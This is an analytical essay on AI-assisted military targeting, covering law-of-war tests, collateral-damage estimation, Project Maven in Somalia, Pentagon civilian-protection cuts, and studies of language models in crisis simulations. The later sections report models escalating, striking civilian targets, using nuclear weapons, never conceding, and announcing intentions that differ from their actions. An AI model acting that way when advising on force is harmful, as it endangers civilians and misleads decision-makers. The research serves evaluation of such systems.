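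The leading commentaries do not count a purely political gain in either test. The International Committee of the Red Cross's 1987 commentary on the protocol limits military advantage to gaining ground and weakening the enemy's forces. The 2009 HPCR manual on air and missile warfare excludes any advantage that is solely political or psychological, including a change in the enemy's negotiating position that comes only from frightening its civilians. The Pentagon's law of war manual also rejects lower civilian morale as a military advantage.

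In April 1999, NATO bombed Serbian state television, killing 16 people. A committee that reviewed the campaign for the prosecutor of the Yugoslavia tribunal doubted that stopping propaganda or weakening support for the government could justify the attack. It accepted the attack because the network also carried military communications. As this case shows, a strike with a political benefit can be lawful, but only if it also has a military justification.

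The line between the two kinds of advantage is disputed. Britain and several other states count the advantage from an attack as a whole, not from each bomb, so a commander can count the help that a diversionary strike gives to a landing elsewhere. The United States also treats some economic assets that sustain a war, such as oil sold to pay for it, as military objectives, but many lawyers outside the American government disagree.

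Software must therefore apply the legal tests before any ranking that includes a settlement, and those tests must use the military score alone. In the missile war example, a government that badly wants peace might set *w*, the weight on a lasting ceasefire, at 5. Plan C, the jamming, then leads with 50 + 5 × 50 = 300. An analyst adds plan D, which bombs banks in the capital that the enemy's forces do not use. Plan D has a military score of 0, but the analyst thinks the shock would give a 65% chance of a year-long ceasefire. It scores 0 + 5 × 65 = 325 and goes to the top of the list, although it is plainly illegal. Similarly, if the program tests proportionality by comparing civilian deaths with the combined score, a hoped-for peace will seem to justify killing more people.

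A commander may still decide against a lawful strike for the sake of the settlement, because no rule requires attacking everything the law permits. Killing the missile general passes both tests. His death is not civilian harm, and the extra deaths in a longer war do not fit easily into a test about the harm expected from one attack. An envoy who comes forward under a white flag has had legal protection since the Hague rules of 1899, but a general who telephones mediators from his headquarters has none, so any decision to spare him would be a matter of policy.

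### "Could we" and "should we"

In British practice, according to *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* (Summers, 2026), the legal adviser addresses "could we?", meaning whether a strike would comply with international law, and the policy adviser addresses "should we?" A lawful strike may anger a third party whose support an eventual settlement needs, split a coalition, or lose the help of local people who provide intelligence. In Summers's view, no fixed rule answers "should we?" because the political situation keeps changing.

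Summers thinks Western forces cannot keep their present form of oversight and also target at machine speed, and therefore proposes redesigning oversight. Allied governments would agree now, before the systems are fully integrated, on which judgments people must keep making. They would also use the technology that speeds up targeting to improve oversight.

The proposal is sensible, although Summers overstates the problem by writing that AI "reaches the verdict itself", because Maven's users still choose a target and order the strike. The number of cases is a harder problem. At 1,000 targets a day and five minutes for each, a headquarters would need nine policy advisers working ten-hour days, or a rule for choosing which targets advisers review. Writing that rule would require predicting which strikes are politically sensitive, which is much of the adviser's job.

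Software could help by preparing the file for a strike decision. For a compound where a wanted commander is staying, it could show which ally has troops in the district, how the last strike there affected relations with the elders, and whether the foreign ministry has answered. A person would still decide whether to strike, but with less searching.

### Lists, estimates and approval levels

American targeting staffs keep a no-strike list and a restricted target list. The no-strike list contains places such as hospitals, mosques and embassies, which the law or the rules of engagement protect. Doctrine mentions friendly relations with local people and governments among the reasons for adding a place, so political cost has long been a factor in what goes on the list. The restricted target list contains valid targets that forces may attack only under certain conditions, for example after asking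 the headquarters that imposed the restriction.

The missile general belongs on the second list. Entering him as a protected person would misstate the law, and staff would have to undo the entry if the talks collapsed. A restriction could require the defence minister's consent for any strike on his headquarters, and could expire after two weeks unless a diplomat renewed it.

If a target is on neither list, the staff estimates how many civilians a strike might harm. The American method for estimating collateral damage has five levels. Analysts begin by confirming the target and checking for civilians nearby, then consider the size of the weapon's effects, different weapons and fuses, and the structure of the surrounding buildings. Only if these steps leave a risk do they estimate casualties. In simplified form, the estimate is:

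expected casualties = people per square metre × area affected × share of those people harmed

Suppose a strike would affect 2,000 square metres of offices and harm a quarter of the people inside. The offices hold one person per 10 square metres by day and one per 100 at night. The estimate is 50 people harmed by day and 5 at night, so a planner can cut it by 90% by waiting until dark.

The estimate then determines who must approve the strike. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, air commanders needed Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld's approval for any strike expected to kill more than 30 civilians. That July, the *New York Times* reported that they had proposed more than 50 such strikes and that Rumsfeld had approved them all. The threshold was a political choice, since the law does not distinguish 30 deaths from 31. It made a political leader answerable for those strikes but, as far as that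 report shows, did not prevent any.

This process suits software well because its inputs are mostly physical, but it has two large gaps. First, it counts twenty people the same way whether they are the enemy's cousins or villagers who had just started to cooperate with the government. Second, the estimate is worthless if analysts have misidentified the building, as they may have done with the school in Minab, Iran, in February 2026. If a school is recorded as a barracks, the program will count the children as soldiers or omit them.

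### Does civilian harm help the enemy?

To give those twenty people a political weight, a staff would need to know how their deaths would change everyone else's behaviour. Stanley McChrystal, who commanded American and NATO forces in Afghanistan, had a rule of thumb, which ProPublica reports as "insurgent math", that every innocent person killed creates at least ten new enemies. The ten was meant to get soldiers' attention and was not a measurement. Social scientists have since looked for the effect in data.

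In a 2012 study of Iraq, Luke Condra and Jacob Shapiro combined military records of more than 190,000 attacks with press-based records of nearly 60,000 civilian deaths. They followed districts week by week from 2004 to 2009 to see whether insurgent attacks in a district changed after civilian deaths there rose. Comparing each district with itself over time avoids confusing the effect of civilian deaths with lasting differences between violent and calm districts. The method also relies on civilian deaths being partly a matter of chance, such as whether a family drives past during a firefight.

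Insurgent attacks rose after coalition forces killed civilians and fell after insurgents killed them. Condra and Shapiro think this is because people angry with the coalition stop telling its soldiers where the bombs are, while people angry with the insurgents start telling them. But the reaction varied with local politics. They found no rise in attacks after coalition killings in mixed Sunni and Shia districts, and no fall after insurgent killings in Sunni areas, where the insurgency was most popular.

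The study has the usual weaknesses of wartime data. Newspapers miss deaths in remote places, and soldiers cannot record attacks they never see. Commanders may also have sent more troops to a district after a bad week, which would give insurgents more targets. The most important limitation is that the study measures attacks in the following days, while a settlement depends on what people will accept years later.

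Jason Lyall, Graeme Blair and Kosuke Imai measured attitudes instead. In early 2011 their interviewers questioned 2,754 men in 204 villages across five mainly Pashtun provinces of Afghanistan. Asking a villager directly whether he supports the Taliban is dangerous and invites a false answer, so they used an endorsement experiment. The interviewers asked each man his opinion of several policies, such as prison reform. They randomly chose which men heard only the policy, which heard that the Taliban supported it, and which heard that the foreign coalition did.

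Suppose, with invented figures, that 60% of men whom the coalition has not harmed like a reform, and 55% like it when they hear that the coalition supports it. Among men whom the coalition has harmed, the figures are 60% and 45%. The coalition's endorsement lowers approval of the reform by 5 points in the first group and 15 in the second, so support for the coalition is 10 points lower among the men it harmed. This comparison measures the difference without requiring anyone to criticize the coalition.

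Lyall, Blair and Imai found that harm by the coalition was associated with lower support for the coalition and higher support for the Taliban. Harm by the Taliban was not associated with the opposite shift. An insurgent group could apparently harm its own people and lose less support than foreigners would. But the researchers randomly assigned only the endorsements, not the harm. Men who lived near Taliban positions may have been more likely to suffer coalition attacks and also more likely to sympathise with the Taliban already, and statistical controls can only partly correct for this. The survey also excluded women and measured opinions, which may not affect what villagers do.

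### From one war to another

These results agree with Dell and Querubin's finding that bombing in Vietnam strengthened the Viet Cong. This agreement across three wars and three methods is encouraging for anyone who wants to put a political cost into a decision aid. In all three wars, however, American-led forces were fighting insurgents who lived among the population.

Civilian deaths had different effects even in the two most similar wars, Afghanistan and Iraq. In a 2010 study, Condra and Shapiro, with Joseph Felter and Radha Iyengar, found that civilian deaths caused by international forces in Afghanistan led to a lasting increase in insurgent violence, which they attributed to revenge. They found no similar lasting reaction in Iraq and suggested that such effects may be specific to each conflict. A system trained on one of these wars would have wrongly predicted the effects of civilian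 deaths in the other, although the same army fought both in the same decade.

Lyall's 2009 study of Chechnya compared villages that Russian artillery had shelled, often more or less at random, with similar villages that it had not. Insurgent attacks afterwards fell by 24% in the shelled villages relative to the others. Fear, flight or the loss of fighters could each explain the drop, and fewer attacks do not mean that Chechens accepted Russian rule. But a program designed to minimise future attacks could recommend shelling villages if it were given this study as data. The legal limit on civilian harm therefore has to remain a constraint that no political forecast can override.

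The missile war resembles the Iraqi and Afghan cases even less, because its fighters are regular soldiers who do not depend on villagers' silence. Civilian deaths might matter by changing the enemy public's willingness to accept terms or an ally's willingness to lend its airfields, but neither the Iraqi nor the Afghan study measured those. A staff could reasonably presume that the effect runs in the same direction and ask a regional specialist whether it does, but it should not reuse the studies' coefficients.

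### Somalia before and after Maven

Supporters of AI targeting argue that it will lower this political cost by making strikes more precise. Data from Somalia allow an early, rough check of that claim. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), drawing on the journalist Katrina Manson's book about the project, recounts that Maven's image-recognition software reached Baledogle airbase, where American special forces were stationed, in December 2017. Airwars, a British group that tracks civilian harm, and The Intercept compared the two years before that date with the two years after. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) gives the main figures, from which deaths per strike can be calculated.

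| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian casualties | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Most of the increase in civilian deaths came from the larger number of strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The additional strikes therefore account for 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the higher death rate per strike accounts for the other 19. The rise in the share of strikes that harmed civilians is small enough that, with so few strikes, it could be due to chance.

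Maven may have contributed to the number of strikes, because one of its purposes was to find more targets faster. But the rules also changed in March 2017, when President Trump declared part of Somalia an area of active hostilities. The administration loosened the requirement of near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be hurt. It also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military used more private contractors.

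The Intercept (2019) reported that Amnesty International had already blamed the wider mandate for civilian deaths, including those of three men killed on 12 November 2017, a few weeks before Maven arrived. Africa Command replied that a retired general had misdescribed its targeting standards but declined, for security reasons, to say what they were. Splitting the earlier period at March 2017 would separate the new rules from the new software a little better, but it would leave very few strikes on either side.

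The counts are uncertain. New America's *An Alleged Turkish Strike in Somalia Emphasizes the Challenge of Tracking Strikes* warns that several forces operate in Somalia, so a monitor with broad criteria may attribute another country's strike to the United States. Official figures, in contrast, may undercount deaths. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* estimates 91 to 167 civilian deaths since the campaign began in 2007, of which American forces have confirmed five.

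Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, concludes that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or improved accuracy. The data support this conclusion but do not show that Maven caused the extra deaths. The Pentagon rarely says which strikes used AI, so outsiders cannot compare strikes with and without it. Palantir told Airwars and The Intercept that Maven's technology is critical to protecting civilians in war. The article includes no reply from the Pentagon.

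The comparison would now be harder to repeat. *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year* (DeCamp, 2026) reports that Africa Command had announced at least 104 strikes in Somalia in 2026 by the start of December, but had stopped publishing casualty estimates and assessments of civilian harm in 2025.

### The Pentagon's civilian-harm programme

For a few years the Pentagon employed people to ask some of the questions that the estimates leave out. According to CIVIC, a group that campaigns for civilians in war, the Pentagon's 2022 action plan on civilian harm created a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence and put advisers in every combatant command. Congress wrote the center into law. The advisers tried to build a picture of daily life in combat zones, and some served as a "red team", arguing against proposed strikes.

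Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, wanted to cut the civilian-protection programme in early 2025 and asked the top commanders to choose how. Defense One's *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (2026) reports that nine commanders chose the mildest option, a 65% cut in staff, and two asked to keep everything. Central Command wanted to keep all 16 of its advisers and warned that losing them would raise the risk of misidentifying targets. Hegseth cut the programme from just under 200 people to about two dozen, and Central Command had one adviser left when the Iran war began.

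The commanders had military reasons for their support. They defended the advisers as a way to hit the right target, and according to the Central Command memo, the work made its forces "more lethal". This matters because a political cost is easier to keep in a strike decision when the person who raises it also prevents wasted missiles. Nobody can show that a full staff would have prevented the strike in Minab, as current and former members of the programme told ProPublica.

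In May 2026 the DoD Office of Inspector General (2026) published its evaluation of the action plan. Stars and Stripes (2026) reported that the cuts were increasing risks to missions and might violate federal law. Just Security concludes from the evaluation that the Pentagon is breaking both the law and its own policy. The military had also stopped funding a database of civilian harm. The Intercept (2026) noted that, on the day the evaluation came out, the commander of the Iran campaign said the United States had no means to corroborate reports of strikes on schools and hospitals. Without records of civilian harm, designers could not test any estimate of it against what happened.

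The centre shrank from 40 people to nine during 2025 while developing an AI assistant to speed up its assessments, according to *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (Turse, 2026). An assistant could help sort witness reports and photographs, but it cannot replace a database that the Pentagon scrapped or influence targeting decisions if officers don't consult it.

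The programme may be partly revived. In April 2026 Elbridge Colby, the undersecretary for policy, proposed restarting it with 70 full-time staff and moving the centre from the Army to the Joint Staff, and the commanders supported this. In late August, Defense One reported that the revival could happen soon. The Pentagon's delayed annual report, which also became public in August, recorded 153 civilians killed in 2025. Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026) notes that two strikes in Yemen accounted for more than 140 of them. In September, the United States sent no delegation to a meeting at NATO headquarters of the civilian-protection group it had co-founded, according to Allam and Rose's *US absent as western powers meet on wartime protections for civilians* (2026).

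### Features that buyers seldom request

*America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (Hudson, 2026) proposes that credible evidence of grave civilian harm should suspend an AI targeting system in comparable missions until independent reviewers have examined the data and the approvals. The idea comes from software engineering, where a team that exceeds its "error budget" stops releasing new features until it has fixed the problem. A defence bill in the House of Representatives would extend the Pentagon's AI policy to systems that influence planning and target development, but it contains no automatic pause. The weakness of a stop rule is that someone has to judge whether the evidence is credible. A command that would lose its main targeting system by confirming a massacre has a strong reason not to confirm it, so someone outside the command would have to make that judgment.

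Other protections would work before the strike. Larry Lewis, a longtime researcher on civilian casualties at the research organisation CNA, proposed several with Andrew Ilachinski in 2022. Software could warn an operator when people enter the area after the staff has finished its damage estimate, detect that a vehicle being tracked may have been confused with another, or recognise a red cross on a roof. None of these requires a theory of how wars end, and image recognition has improved greatly since then. Lewis complains that militaries rarely ask for such features. Companies build what the contract specifies, and the army judged Maven's developers by how efficient targeting became. A buyer who wanted the first warning could test it cheaply at the next Scarlet Dragon exercise by sending actors into the target area once the estimate is complete and checking whether the system alerts anyone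 before the weapon is released.

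## How language models weigh political and military ends

Image recognition can find a red cross on a roof, but most political facts about a target exist only in words, such as a mediator's report or a sentence in a directive about a lasting settlement. Older planning software could use such material only after analysts had converted it. A language model can read it directly, without a hand-built model of the enemy's society.

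A language model's recommendations also imply a weight *w* on a lasting ceasefire. Researchers have to infer this weight from the model's answers, because it isn't written in a formula where people can see and dispute it. This matters in practice because Maven's users already work with language models.

### Estimating weights that nobody set

*The Prompt War* (Chupilkin, 2025) used a conjoint experiment, a survey method in which respondents read versions of the same story that differ in a few details. Each of its five stories cast the model as the leader of a nuclear-armed power whose staff has presented a plan of attack, such as an invasion to remove suspected weapons of mass destruction or an air campaign to protect civilians. Seven details could each take one of two values, which gives 2⁷ = 128 versions of each story and 640 scenarios in all. Chupilkin gave each scenario to OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini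 100 times and asked for a score from 0 (definitely do not invade) to 100 (definitely invade).

The average score was 35. The table shows how much it changed when each detail went from its low value to its high one.

| Detail | Low value | High value | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic support | 25% | 65% | +25.6 |
| Chance of quick victory | 30% or less | 70% or more | +22.9 |
| International condemnation | Limited | Universal | −8.9 |
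| Own military deaths | 1,000 or fewer | 10,000 or more | −7.6 |
| Economic loss | 2% of GDP or less | 5% or more | −6.5 |
| Civilian deaths | 5,000 or fewer | 10,000 or more | −5.7 |
| Window of opportunity | Stable for a year | Closing soon | +1.1 |

The four costs together lower the score by 28.8 points. That is slightly more than high domestic support adds, but much less than the 48.4 points that high support and likely victory together add.

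These numbers are weights of the same kind as *w*, but they depend on the ranges that Chupilkin chose. The high value for the attacker's own deaths is at least ten times the low one, whereas for civilian deaths it may be only double. If the stories had compared 500 civilian deaths with 500,000, the effect might have been far larger. The table therefore doesn't show that the model gave less weight to the death of a foreign civilian than to the death of one of the attacker's soldiers.

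Negative consequences also lowered the score more when the public supported the war. Universal condemnation took 12.3 points off the score when domestic support was high, but only 5.6 when it was low. Chupilkin suggests that low support already pushes the score towards zero, so the other details have little effect.

Three of the five plans end with the attacker installing a new government, but none of the seven details concerns whether the population would accept it. The experiment can therefore measure how much weight language models give to winning quickly, but not how much they give to what happens afterward. Adding an eighth detail, such as the chance that the new government would last five years, would make this measurable but double the number of scenarios to 1,280.

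Chupilkin gave one of the stories, about a war over a sphere of influence, to four other models. The average score ranged from 2 for GPT-4o to 39 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Domestic support raised the score in every model, but a better chance of victory lowered Claude's by 7.7 points, which Chupilkin takes as a sign that the model struggled with the scenario. A headquarters that replaced one of these models with another would have received different advice on going to war, even with the same instructions.

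### Experiments on escalation

Concern about such advice grew after a 2024 experiment by Rivera and colleagues. Five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, played national leaders, and another model described the consequences of their decisions. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) reports that every model escalated at first by a statistically significant amount. Peaceful actions were more common than escalation overall, but most models occasionally chose extreme violence or nuclear weapons. Xu and colleagues found similar results with 12 newer models in 2025.

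*Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025) uses fixed questions because free-running simulations are hard to repeat exactly. The team, from CSIS and Scale AI, wrote 400 scenarios with two or three possible answers and swapped the countries in them to produce 66,473 questions. The benchmark covers escalation, intervention, cooperation and alliances. Among the seven models tested, Qwen2 72B and the smallest Llama 3.1 model recommended escalation significantly more often than GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did.

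The models' advice also depended on which country asked for it. When the choice was between force and no force, three of the models recommended force to the United States and Britain more than half the time, but no model did so for China, India or Russia. The pattern mostly held when Jensen and colleagues excluded scenarios that applied only to certain countries and used only those that all five countries shared.

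The options offered also affected the results. Gemini 1.5 Pro often chose force when the alternative was to use none, but mostly chose to threaten force once that was an option. In one scenario, a country that considers a border treaty unfair can either accept it or send troops to occupy the area in the hope of negotiating a better border. It cannot offer money for the land or propose arbitration. A benchmark built this way measures a model's readiness to use force, but provides little evidence about its ability to find a deal.

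In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) studied how GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 chose targets in 90 simulated crises set in three regions. All three models chose some civilian targets, with breach rates from 16.7% to 66.7%. Llama chose an average of 3.47 strikes on civilian targets per simulation, while Gemini chose 0.90. Drinkall also assigned strikes a simulated number of civilian casualties, which rose from an average of 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones.

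These were ordinary commercial models without a military's safeguards. A no-strike list outside the model would have blocked strikes on the protected sites it covered, which is a good reason to enforce legal limits outside the model. But the list would not stop a model from accepting more and more civilian deaths around lawful targets as a war went on.

### Concessions in a nuclear crisis

The most elaborate of these experiments, reported in *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), used newer models. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 options that ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

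At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. No model ever chose any of the eight available concessions, even when it was losing badly. The mildest action any model took was to return to the starting line, which made up 6.9% of all choices.

This result is worrying for anyone who hopes that a language model will recommend a settlement, but the design of the game may explain part of it. Every game ended with a winner and a loser, and recording only that outcome leaves out the losses from fighting, which a deal would spare both sides. Both sides also chose simultaneously, so neither could make its concession depend on the other's in the same turn. A fairer test of willingness to settle would let one side make an offer that the other could accept, and would count each side's losses in the final score.

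GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games against other models but won six of eight with a deadline. Its median peak escalation rose from 175 to 900 on a scale where 450 meant tactical nuclear use and 1,000 meant all-out nuclear war. Two of its games reached 1,000, both because the simulation randomly made some actions more extreme than the model had chosen. Payne notes that the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may have contributed. Even so, a military that tested GPT-5.2 only in open-ended crises could have judged it cautious and then used it in ceasefire talks with a deadline.

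The studies after Rivera's experiment show that escalation varies greatly with the model, the options and the time available. It would now be misleading to call language models warlike in general. Developers have since released stronger models, so the specific rates are useful mainly as examples of what to measure.

### Finding terms that both sides accept

Other researchers have tested language models as mediators. The best-known system is the Habermas Machine, which Tessler and colleagues introduced in 2024. One model drafts a statement for a group that disagrees, another predicts which members would endorse it, and the system revises the draft after members criticise it. *Habermolt* (2026) reports that participants in a large British study rated its statements above those of human mediators. The margin was modest, with slightly more than 56% preferring the machine's statements, according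 to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026).

*Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) uses "common ground" to mean statements that people accept for the purposes of the conversation, without necessarily believing them. A political settlement doesn't require belief either, but accepting one can be harder to reverse. Someone who endorses a statement about British policy can change their mind the next day and lose nothing, whereas an army that has withdrawn from a ridge may not be able to retake it.

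A project during the war in Gaza came closer to a real negotiation. From April to July 2024, Konya, Thorburn and colleagues (2025), in *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground*, worked with more than 100 peacebuilders from three groups: Israeli Jews, Palestinian citizens of Israel, and Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza. Participants wrote statements and voted on each other's. One of the methods for ranking the statements gave each of them its lowest level of agreement in any group:

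score = min(agreement in group 1, agreement in group 2, agreement in group 3)

Suppose the three groups support one statement by 95%, 90% and 40%, and another by 75%, 72% and 70%. The first has the higher average, but each statement is scored by its lowest level of support from any group, so the first scores 40 and the second scores 70. This rule suits a settlement much better than an average, because a single group that rejects the terms may be able to restart the war.

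GPT-4 models then condensed the best statements into a short list. People from all sides reviewed the wording, and the participants voted again. Every final statement had the support of at least 84% of each group. Five demands to world leaders had at least 90%, and the participants ranked "an immediate ceasefire and release of all hostages" first.

This was a real achievement during a war, but the participants already worked for peace and none was negotiating for a government or an armed group. The demands also avoided the hardest questions, such as who would govern which land. The language models mainly did the drafting, while the voting and the ranking rule identified the common ground. Konya and colleagues present the project as a case study, and it had no comparison group with human drafters.

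Drafting full peace terms is harder, as the gaps in CSIS's draft agreements for Ukraine showed.

### Judging whether a ceasefire will hold

Forecasts are easier to test than recommendations because events eventually show whether they were right, but testers must make sure the model did not learn the outcome in training. In *When AI Navigates the Fog of War*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) tested five models on the opening days of the Iran war, which began after the models' training ended. They chose 11 moments between 27 February and 6 March 2026, gave the models the news published before each one, and asked 42 questions with checkable answers.

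If a model gives an event the probability *p*, and *y* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, its score is:

score = 1 − |*p* − *y*|

The models averaged 0.72, compared with 0.5 for a forecaster who always says 50%. They did better on economic questions (0.79), such as those about energy supplies, than on questions about leadership and diplomatic signals (0.67). They averaged 0.61 on the last four questions, which were the most closely related to a settlement and included whether Iran would seek ceasefire talks and whether the fighting would ease.

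This scoring rule rewards overconfidence. If an event has a 70% chance of happening, a forecaster who says 70% can expect to score 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58, while one who says 100% can expect 0.70. Proper scoring rules favour honest probabilities. Squared error is one such rule, where lower scores are better, and it gives the honest forecaster an average of 0.21 and the overconfident one 0.30. Li and colleagues acknowledge that assertive answers can inflate the scores, and they treat the numbers as secondary to the models' reasoning.

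Some of that reasoning applies to the missile general. By 6 March, Israeli and American strikes had killed Iran's supreme leader and many commanders. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote that "the leadership vacuum means no one has clear authority to negotiate". Gemini 3.1 Flash wrote that Iran's local commanders could act independently, so a central ceasefire order would be hard to carry out. No one had programmed either model with a theory of commitment problems, and both received only news reports. A targeting system that showed such a warning before a strike would be using the political aim as an input. The warnings were plausible, but the study did not test whether the models would have advised against killing those leaders.

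Ceasefire questions also need careful wording. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) includes the question of whether Israel and Iran would break their June 2025 ceasefire by 11 July. The sample answer is that they had broken it within hours, because both sides fired after it took effect. The ceasefire failed by that strict definition, but it still stopped open war for eight months, until the following February. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) includes a question with a clearer answer, which is whether Russian and Ukrainian representatives would sign a written ceasefire before March 2026. But a model trained on many questions of this kind would learn to predict signatures, which are only a proxy for peace.

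Models may also rely on a country's reputation. Nemkova (2026), in *The Limits of LLM Forecasting*, asked GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 whether conflicts in 22 countries would escalate. Llama predicted escalation in every case from the countries that English-language media covered least. GPT-4o predicted no escalations in the countries those media covered most, where five occurred. A simple statistical model that used 11 measures of recent events, but not the country's identity, did better than both. GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 are older models, but the test is easy to repeat with new ones, and the result suggests checking whether a forecast changes when the country's name is changed.

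### Recognising resolve in documents

An analyst often has to judge from speeches and cables whether a government is ready to stop fighting. Current models are good at the reading this requires. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) gave 13 models and three doctoral students the same written instructions and texts from 14 political science studies. Apart from one older, weaker model, the models agreed with the students about as often as the students agreed with each other. The models also disagreed most about the texts that divided the students. A staff could therefore run several models on a speech and send it to a regional specialist if the models' answers differ.

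Agreement about what a text says does not show whether its author is sincere. Payne's games included deception, and the models sometimes badly misjudged it. In one game, Claude was close to winning with one turn left. It noted that GPT-5.2 had failed to follow through on a nuclear threat and concluded that its opponent's resolve "may be cracking". GPT-5.2 then made a much more severe threat and won.

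### Discussing an aim and following it

A model may describe a political aim well and still recommend actions that have little to do with it. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared the choices and explanations of six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and ChatGPT 5.2. The models worked through four crisis exercises that graduate students had already played, picking economic, security and political actions from the same lists as the students. Experts had rated the severity of each action.

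The models' explanations were overwhelmingly cooperative. Stability and de-escalation formed the main argument in about a third of them, and openly adversarial reasons were rare. But in the exercises with two rounds, all six models chose significantly more severe actions in the second. The students escalated too, so the scenarios probably account for some of the rise. A government can also have good reasons to stabilise a crisis with a firm response. Still, the result shows that an officer cannot tell from the tone of an explanation how forceful the recommended action is.

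The models matched the students' choices 25% to 54% of the time in the first round and 16% to 33% in the second. This comparison is a little unfair because the students discussed the first-round results before making their next choices, whereas each model had to decide both rounds for every country in one answer. Agreement with students is also a weak standard, since nobody knows whether the students chose well.

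The same problem affects nearly all of this research. Jensen and colleagues say that their benchmark has no objectively correct answers, and a good settlement is even harder to define than a good response to a border dispute. The exercises also have no real consequences. Human wargames share this weakness, but a model might behave differently in an obvious game than in working software full of real names and reports. Experimenters can reduce this difference by using a real staff's format and documents, but they cannot remove it.

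### Changing the aim and keeping the targets

A better test would measure whether a model's recommendations follow the political aim it has been given. The tester would keep a target list fixed, change only the stated aim, and check whether the model's ranking of the targets changes as experts say it should. This would apply Chupilkin's method, changing one detail at a time, to the political aim, and it would not require a universal standard for a good settlement.

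For the missile war, the list might contain 40 targets, each with a one-page file that includes political facts. The file on the headquarters would mention the general's talks with mediators. The tester would write two aims:

- **Aim 1:** The present enemy government signs a ceasefire and is able to enforce it.
- **Aim 2:** The enemy's missile force stays out of action for as long as possible, whoever governs the country.

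Ten experts, including targeting officers, regional specialists and former mediators, would rank the targets under each aim without seeing one another's answers. The tester would then keep only the pairs of targets whose order at least eight experts agree on. Some pairs should reverse order when the aim changes. For example, the missile depot should rank above the headquarters under aim 1 and below it under aim 2. Other pairs should stay in the same order, such as a depot full of working missiles and a yard of wooden decoys. If the experts agreed on very few pairs, that would support the sceptics' view that political judgment is too contested to automate.

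The model would rank the list many times under each aim, with the targets in random order, and explain its ranking. It would also rank the list under a reworded version of aim 1 that means the same thing, because a model that is merely sensitive to wording would change its ranking then as well. The results for three models might look like this, with invented figures:

| | Explanations that discuss the aim | Pairs that switch when they should | Pairs that switch after mere rewording |
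|---|---|---|---|
| Model P | 98% | 12% | 10% |
| Model Q | 97% | 81% | 9% |
| Model R | 95% | 80% | 74% |

All three models discuss the aim fluently, but only model Q's ranking follows it. Model P gives almost the same ranking whatever the aim, and model R's ranking changes almost as much when the aim stays the same as when it changes. A reader could not distinguish the models by their explanations alone. The tester should also check that the pairs that ought to stay in order do so, since a model could switch the right pairs by reshuffling everything.

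Harder versions of the test could state the political aim on page nine of a directive instead of in the question. Others could add a deadline, change the country's name, or let the model refer a target to the foreign ministry instead of ranking it. Human staffs should take the same test, because officers may also write about the settlement in the first paragraph and then rank the targets as they always have.

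A good result would show that a model applies a stated aim as experts would, but the experts may be wrong about what leads to peace. The result would also apply only to the version tested, so a command would have to repeat the test whenever its supplier updated the model. The command could reuse the experts' rankings as long as the tester never published them, since a later model might otherwise learn the answers in training.

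## The 2026 Iran war as a test

A military staff can check whether a target list follows the political aim only if its government has stated one. President Trump stated several aims within a week of the United States and Israel attacking Iran on 28 February 2026, so it would have been hard to write the war's purpose into software. American forces used Maven to strike targets very quickly, but the high rate of strikes settled little.

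### The stated aims

Geo News' *Has Trump achieved his goals in the war with Iran?* (2026), a Reuters review from mid-June, goes through what Trump had said the war was for:

- Shortly after the first strikes, he said he wanted to destroy Iran's ballistic missile capabilities and make sure that it never had a nuclear weapon.
- He called the death of the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, on 28 February the Iranian people's "single greatest chance" to take over their government.
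- On 2 March he said that Iran must stop arming and funding armed groups in Iraq, Lebanon, Gaza and Yemen.
- On 6 March he said that the war would end only with "unconditional surrender" and a new, "acceptable" leader.

The war then produced another aim. Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz, through which ships carry about a fifth of the world's oil and gas. In July the United States resumed its attacks to end Iran's control of the strait, as Gulf News' *Iran says progress in Oman talks on Strait of Hormuz management* (2026) reported.

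The table sets the earlier aims beside the results that Reuters found in June.

| Aim | Signs of success | Signs of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Destroy the missile force | After a month, a third of the missiles destroyed and another third probably damaged, destroyed or buried | Iran fired at Kuwait, Bahrain and Israel in June |
| Weaken other forces | 161 naval ships destroyed, 82% of air defences knocked out, no air force missions | Speedboats, mines and drones still closed the strait |
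| Prevent a nuclear weapon | Iran has not built one | Iran still needed less than a year to build one, the same estimate as after the strikes of June 2025 |
| Cut off armed groups | The groups are much less effective | Much of the damage came before the war, and Iran has not agreed to stop its support |
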